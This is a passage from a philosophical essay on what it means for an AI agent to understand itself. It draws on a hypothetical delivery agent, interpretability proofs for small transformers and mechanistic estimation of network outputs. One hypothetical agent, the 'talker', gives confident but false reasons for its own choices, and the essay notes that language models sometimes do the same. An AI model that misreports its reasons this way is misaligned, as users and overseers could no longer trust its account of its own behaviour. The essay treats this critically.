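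De Regt can reply that scientists learn a lot from models they know to be idealized or fictional. The molecules of an ideal gas, for instance, have no size. The delivery agent similarly idealizes itself when it says it takes the shortest route, which is false on mornings when its planner runs out of time. This seems a good defense of simplifications, but it is a weaker defense of reasons an agent has made up, because a simplification usually comes with some idea of where it stops working. Physicists know, for example, that the ideal gas is a bad model of a very dense gas.

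### Saying more with less

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, you understand something better when you can produce more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

Suppose the delivery agent wants to store its first stop for each of 1,000 mornings, and already has the lists of addresses. Each stop is one of eight addresses, which takes 3 bits to record, so the whole record takes 3,000 bits. If the agent stores its one-line rule, it only has to add which 100 mornings broke the rule and where it went on those, which takes about 745 bits. Adding "unless a parcel contains urgent medicine" to the rule saves about 60 more bits, but those words take up 320 bits as ordinary computer text, so they aren't worth including for this record. But patients care most about that part of the rule, which is why Wilkenfeld's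 account has to be about *useful* information.

A program's source code is a problem for this account because it is a short, perfectly accurate description of everything the program will do, yet finding an output from it may require running the program. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fit into a short program that determines the whole network. Someone who had that program would still not know why AlphaZero made a particular move.

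The natural reply is to count the work needed to extract information from a description as well as the description's length. The same essay suggests describing AlphaZero by a series of programs, starting with a short one that takes very long to run, with each later program longer but faster. A self-model could likewise be longer than the agent's source code and still be better for understanding the agent, because it gives answers sooner.

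Chance causes a different difficulty. If an agent tosses a fair coin at every fork, nobody can compress the record of 1,000 turns to much less than 1,000 bits, but "I toss a coin" is all there is to understand. Computer scientists deal with this using a measure called sophistication, which counts only the bits that describe a pattern and ignores those that merely pick out one random-looking case that fits it. By that measure, the coin-tosser has almost nothing to compress, so its long record doesn't count against its self-understanding.

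### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm.

Questions like this separate two theories the delivery agent might have of itself. On an ordinary morning, "I go to the nearest address" and "I take the shortest route" both correctly predict its first stop. If roadworks had made the nearest address hard to reach, the agent would have gone somewhere else, and only the theory about routes predicts that.

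In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that had proved it wouldn't take the $10 could also prove any claim about what would follow if it did. Woodward's questions avoid this because they are about what would happen if something from outside changed one fact and left the rest of the system alone. What the agent has proved about its own choice then doesn't settle the answer. However, an agent that reasons only by proof from its source code would need an extra rule for supposing such a change.

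An agent could answer all of these questions by running its program on altered inputs, without understanding anything. But each run answers only one question, and if 20 yes-or-no facts could affect a choice, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations to try. An agent that knows that only two of the facts matter can describe what it would do in all of them with four short statements. Woodward asks for this kind of relation between the facts and the act. An agent could discover the relation from its runs, but until it does, it has only their results.

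### How short a proof about a network can be

Researchers have found ways to measure how well they understand a neural network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that it gets at least a certain share of its inputs right. Anyone can prove this by checking every input, without understanding the network, but a good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

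Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differed only in their random starting points. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1, so a 50 gets roughly 480 times as much as a 45. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that used varying amounts of this explanation.

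| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof uses a fact about how these networks combine what they attend to. To show that the network gets the input 5, 20, 50, 30 right, the proof only has to check inputs that keep the 50 and the final 30 and contain only one of the other two numbers. That leaves on the order of 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of numbers to check.

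The shorter proofs save more work by assuming the worst about every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the largest number in the input affects two parts of the network. If a proof takes the worst case for each part separately, it may assume the largest number is 50 in one part and 12 in the other, which can't happen. The trick in the table is to move the average effect of that number from one part to the other before looking for the worst case, which doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

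So shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. In some networks, attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, as the explanation requires, while others had more unexplained variation. With proofs of the same length, networks that fit the explanation better tended to get stronger guarantees, though the relationship was moderate at best.

The networks were right about 99.9% of the time even when the proof guaranteed only 70%. The 30-point gap comes from what the proof left out. Gross and colleagues found such gaps hard to avoid, because a proof must allow for the small errors of several approximations adding up in the worst possible way. In one case the error allowed for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect larger networks to have the same problem, since there may be no short explanation of why random errors don't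 add up.

### Estimating behavior without running the network

If the worst case is extremely unlikely, a good estimate may be more informative than a proof. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization, wants to replace sampling with "mechanistic" estimates, which come from the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes). It admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have.

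The center illustrates this rule by asking what fraction of the whole numbers below 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If you test 1,000 of them and 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start at 50%, since nothing favors even over odd, and assume that testing one number gives no information about the others. The 1,000 tested numbers are only about a millionth of the total, so the estimate stays at almost exactly 50%, which is much closer to the truth.

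For a neural network, take a single unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into 0. If its input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399$$

Getting a typical error of 0.01 by sampling would take about 3,400 runs, whereas the formula takes one line.

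The inputs to deeper layers no longer follow exact bell curves. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track how far these inputs depart from bell curves. Their method runs no inputs through the network. It starts with the distribution of the network's inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together, and corrections that involve three or more units.

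They tested this on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, a network with n units per layer needs about n times less computation than sampling does. (The proof covers a slightly different kind of unit.)

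The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Drawing that many samples would give about a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once. An agent that used its track record to judge whether it would ever do something disastrous would have the same difficulty, because a thousand successes are little evidence against a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

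Depth remains a serious obstacle. In 2026 the center ran a contest to estimate the outputs of random networks with 32 layers. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement by the contest's host, AIcrowd, reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers therefore switched to wider networks with 16 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that one of the center's own methods had a 46-fold advantage with four layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage with 32.

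Trained networks are harder still. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make some of the complicated corrections very important, so the method would need "advice" about which ones to track. Even tiny trained networks can be hard to understand. The center's *AlgZoo* collects uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

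Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling if we also know how training produced the network. They acknowledge that this is a bold claim. It would mean, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so its total over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The center had also hoped that a stronger conjecture was true, that some mechanistic estimate always improves fast enough to keep this total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that this holds in several cases, such as estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments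 satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the stronger conjecture is false in general. The weaker conjecture, about matching sampling, is still open. An agent built like the counterexample could read its own code and still have no steadily growing advantage over someone who runs its program on random inputs.

### When the system is oneself

Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates both measure how well an outsider understands a network. The network that picks the largest of four numbers, for example, has no access to the proof about it. Giving an agent such a proof about itself would help with some things and complicate others.

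A proof about its own behavior could help an agent predict its outputs. Suppose an agent that does the largest-number task uses 34 million operations, once, to prove that it returns the largest number on at least 95% of inputs. It can then forecast its output on a new input with three comparisons, before its network has finished. If all inputs are equally likely, these forecasts will be right at least 95% of the time. But the agent can't learn from the proof which inputs might be in the other 5%.

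An agent may also know things about its past that an outsider can't recover. The Alignment Research Center says most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient reader can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. The center therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it appears. An agent with such a record of its own development could understand itself better than anyone who had only the finished code. Without the record, the agent might gain nothing from having its own code.

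The main complication is that using a self-model can make it wrong. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small random network to imitate a larger one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable during training, because their method has good guarantees only for random weights. An agent that uses a self-model to improve itself may similarly change until the self-model no longer describes it.

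Löb's theorem is a smaller complication. It implies that the agent can't prove that all its own proofs are sound, but the agent can still check any particular proof about itself.

### Six conditions

These accounts, measurements and complications suggest six things that we might require of a self-model before we say that an agent understands itself:

- It gives accurate answers with much less work than running the agent.
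- It covers situations that the agent hasn't met.
- It contains the reasons for the agent's acts, so that the agent can tell what would have changed them.
- It shows the agent where its answers are likely to be wrong.
- It keeps up when the agent changes.
- The agent can use it to guide what it does.

The requirement that a self-model take little computation to use comes from de Regt and Dieks's criterion, and both formal measures also compare that computation with what running the network takes. The requirements for coverage and reasons come mostly from Woodward. The last two conditions matter mainly because the agent is studying itself. Its self-model can change how it behaves and inform its decisions, whereas a physicist's theory of gases doesn't affect the gases.

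Knowing where a self-model fails is closely related to knowing why the agent behaves as it does. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the Alignment Research Center's executive director, gives the example of asking the language model GPT-5.6 to solve randomly generated math problems. We can measure how often it succeeds, but nobody can predict the rate from how the model works. Since we don't know why it succeeds, we don't know what changes to the problems would make it fail. But an agent can learn some of its limits without knowing the reasons for them, as the delivery agent would if it found from its log that its rule usually fails on mornings with urgent medicine.

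### Four agents with perfect records

Imagine four delivery agents that have each forecast their own first stop correctly on 1,000 mornings in a row.

The simulator has a second computer, ten times as fast as its own, that runs a full copy of its planner. The planner doesn't read the forecast, so the simulation avoids the endless regress of program S.

The table-reader looks up its forecast in a table that its makers filled in by running the planner on every possible set of addresses. In a town with 1,000 addresses, there are about 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight, even if we ignore deadlines.

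The caller phones an engineer every morning, who understands the planner perfectly and tells it which address it will go to first.

The talker predicts that it will go to the hospital first and says this is because patients always come first. But its planner just computes the shortest route. The hospital is next door to the depot and gets a delivery every day, so the route has always started there.

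| Condition | Simulator | Table-reader | Caller | Talker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate at low cost | No, it needs a full run | Yes, once the table exists | Yes, for the agent itself | Yes, so far |
| Covers new situations | Yes | Only those in the table | If the engineer answers | No |
| Contains reasons | No | No | No | Only false ones |
| Shows where it fails | Yes, it is exact if the copy is | No | No | No |
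| Keeps up with changes | If it copies the new planner | No | If the engineer does | No |
| Guides the agent | As a warning | As a warning | As a warning | Badly |

The simulator does best, but it can explain little about why it went to the hospital. It can replay the planner's 322,000 steps. It can also move the hospital across town and run the planner again to see whether the distance mattered. If it did this often enough, it might notice that it always takes the shortest route, and it would then understand itself much better. The improvement would come from noticing the pattern, since it already had the simulations.

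The simulator's forecasts are also of limited use in guiding its actions. If a forecast shows that the simulator will deliver medicine late, it can change its plans, but it then needs a new simulation to find out what it will do.

The table falls short as self-understanding even when it is small enough to store. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, a complete table would have 16.8 million entries of 6 bits each, or about 12.6 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. But someone could look up many entries without realizing that the answer is always the largest number. No entry depends on any other, so if the makers change the delivery agent's planner to save battery power, nobody can tell from the table which entries are still right. An agent that knew it had been minimizing distance could guess that its longest routes were the most likely to change.

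In the caller's case, the engineer is the one who understands the agent. Lloyd would be in the agent's position if he had to ask his wife what he was about to order for lunch. If the engineer also explained the planner, and the agent could then answer new questions without calling, the agent would understand itself. It wouldn't matter that it had learned this from someone else, since people often learn about themselves from friends.

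It also doesn't matter whether the forecasts come from inside or outside the agent. Suppose the makers put a copy of the engineer's knowledge in a sealed box inside the agent, and the box gives out one address each morning. The agent now has a self-model, but the rest of the agent still receives only an address, so it knows no more about itself than when it used the phone.

The talker may understand itself least, although it gives the opposite impression. If the hospital moved across town, the talker would still predict that it would go there first, and it would be wrong. Language models sometimes make the same kind of mistake when they explain their own choices.

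De Regt's account doesn't clearly favor the talker, even though the talker's theory is intelligible and gave correct predictions for 1,000 mornings. An ability to predict should cover some situations that haven't come up yet. If we had asked the talker on any of those mornings what it would do if the hospital were far away, it would have given the wrong answer. Its predictions were correct because the question it faced happened to be easy, so it never had much ability to predict itself.

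A different kind of false theory is harder to judge. Suppose another agent believes that a small man in its head measures all the routes and picks the shortest. There is no such man, but the agent correctly predicts how roadworks, deadlines and new addresses would affect it. Hempel and Salmon would deny that it understands itself, while de Regt could say that it does. The false belief may do no harm until something breaks and the agent looks for the fault in a mechanism it doesn't have. Graziano's attention schema would be a self-model of this kind, useful for control but wrong about the mechanism.

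### Which conditions are dispensable

The ability to guide the agent's behavior is the easiest condition to give up. A smoker may know exactly why she smokes and when she will want her next cigarette, and still be unable to stop. She lacks control, but it would be odd to conclude that she misunderstands herself. Even if understanding is a skill that needs some use, she uses hers whenever she correctly predicts what she'll do or explains it to her doctor.

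Keeping up with changes isn't really a separate condition either. An agent that never changes doesn't need it. If an agent changes but its self-model stays the same, it understands the agent it used to be, and it will fail the other conditions when we apply them to the present agent. Keeping up is still worth checking separately, because an agent can stop doing it without noticing.

The requirement that a self-model use little computation is more controversial. Woodward's account doesn't include it, and the agent from the beginning of this section, which knows that it takes the best route but not which route that is, seems to understand itself. A simulator with an infinitely fast computer could answer any question about altered inputs at once, and would seem to lack only a summary of the answers. An agent with limited time does seem to need some quick answers, but they needn't predict its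 exact output. The agent that compares every delivery order can tell at once that a ninth parcel will slow it down, and that it won't deliver urgent medicine late if some route meets every deadline. If it had to run its planner to answer even these questions, knowing the reasons for its acts would be of almost no use to it.

People also disagree about what counts as having reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts explanations as large and as incomprehensible to humans as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them to estimate what the network will do. It calls its aim "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most research on networks aims for partial, human understanding. Someone who thinks understanding means being able to explain something in words will reject this. But if an agent could use such an explanation to work out correctly what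 would have changed its choice, it would meet Woodward's requirement, even if it couldn't tell anyone. The talker shows that being able to put reasons into words is no substitute for this ability. The condition about reasons is the only one that all four agents clearly fail, so it is the hardest to do without.

Self-understanding requires coverage and knowledge of one's limits, but neither has to be complete. If they did, very few agents could understand themselves, because no series of tests can rule out that an agent will behave differently the next morning, and no general method finds every agent's limits. A delivery agent understands its deliveries reasonably well if it knows why it takes its routes and knows not to trust its quick forecasts when it is carrying medicine or a bridge is closed. It may still know very little about what it would do in a different job.
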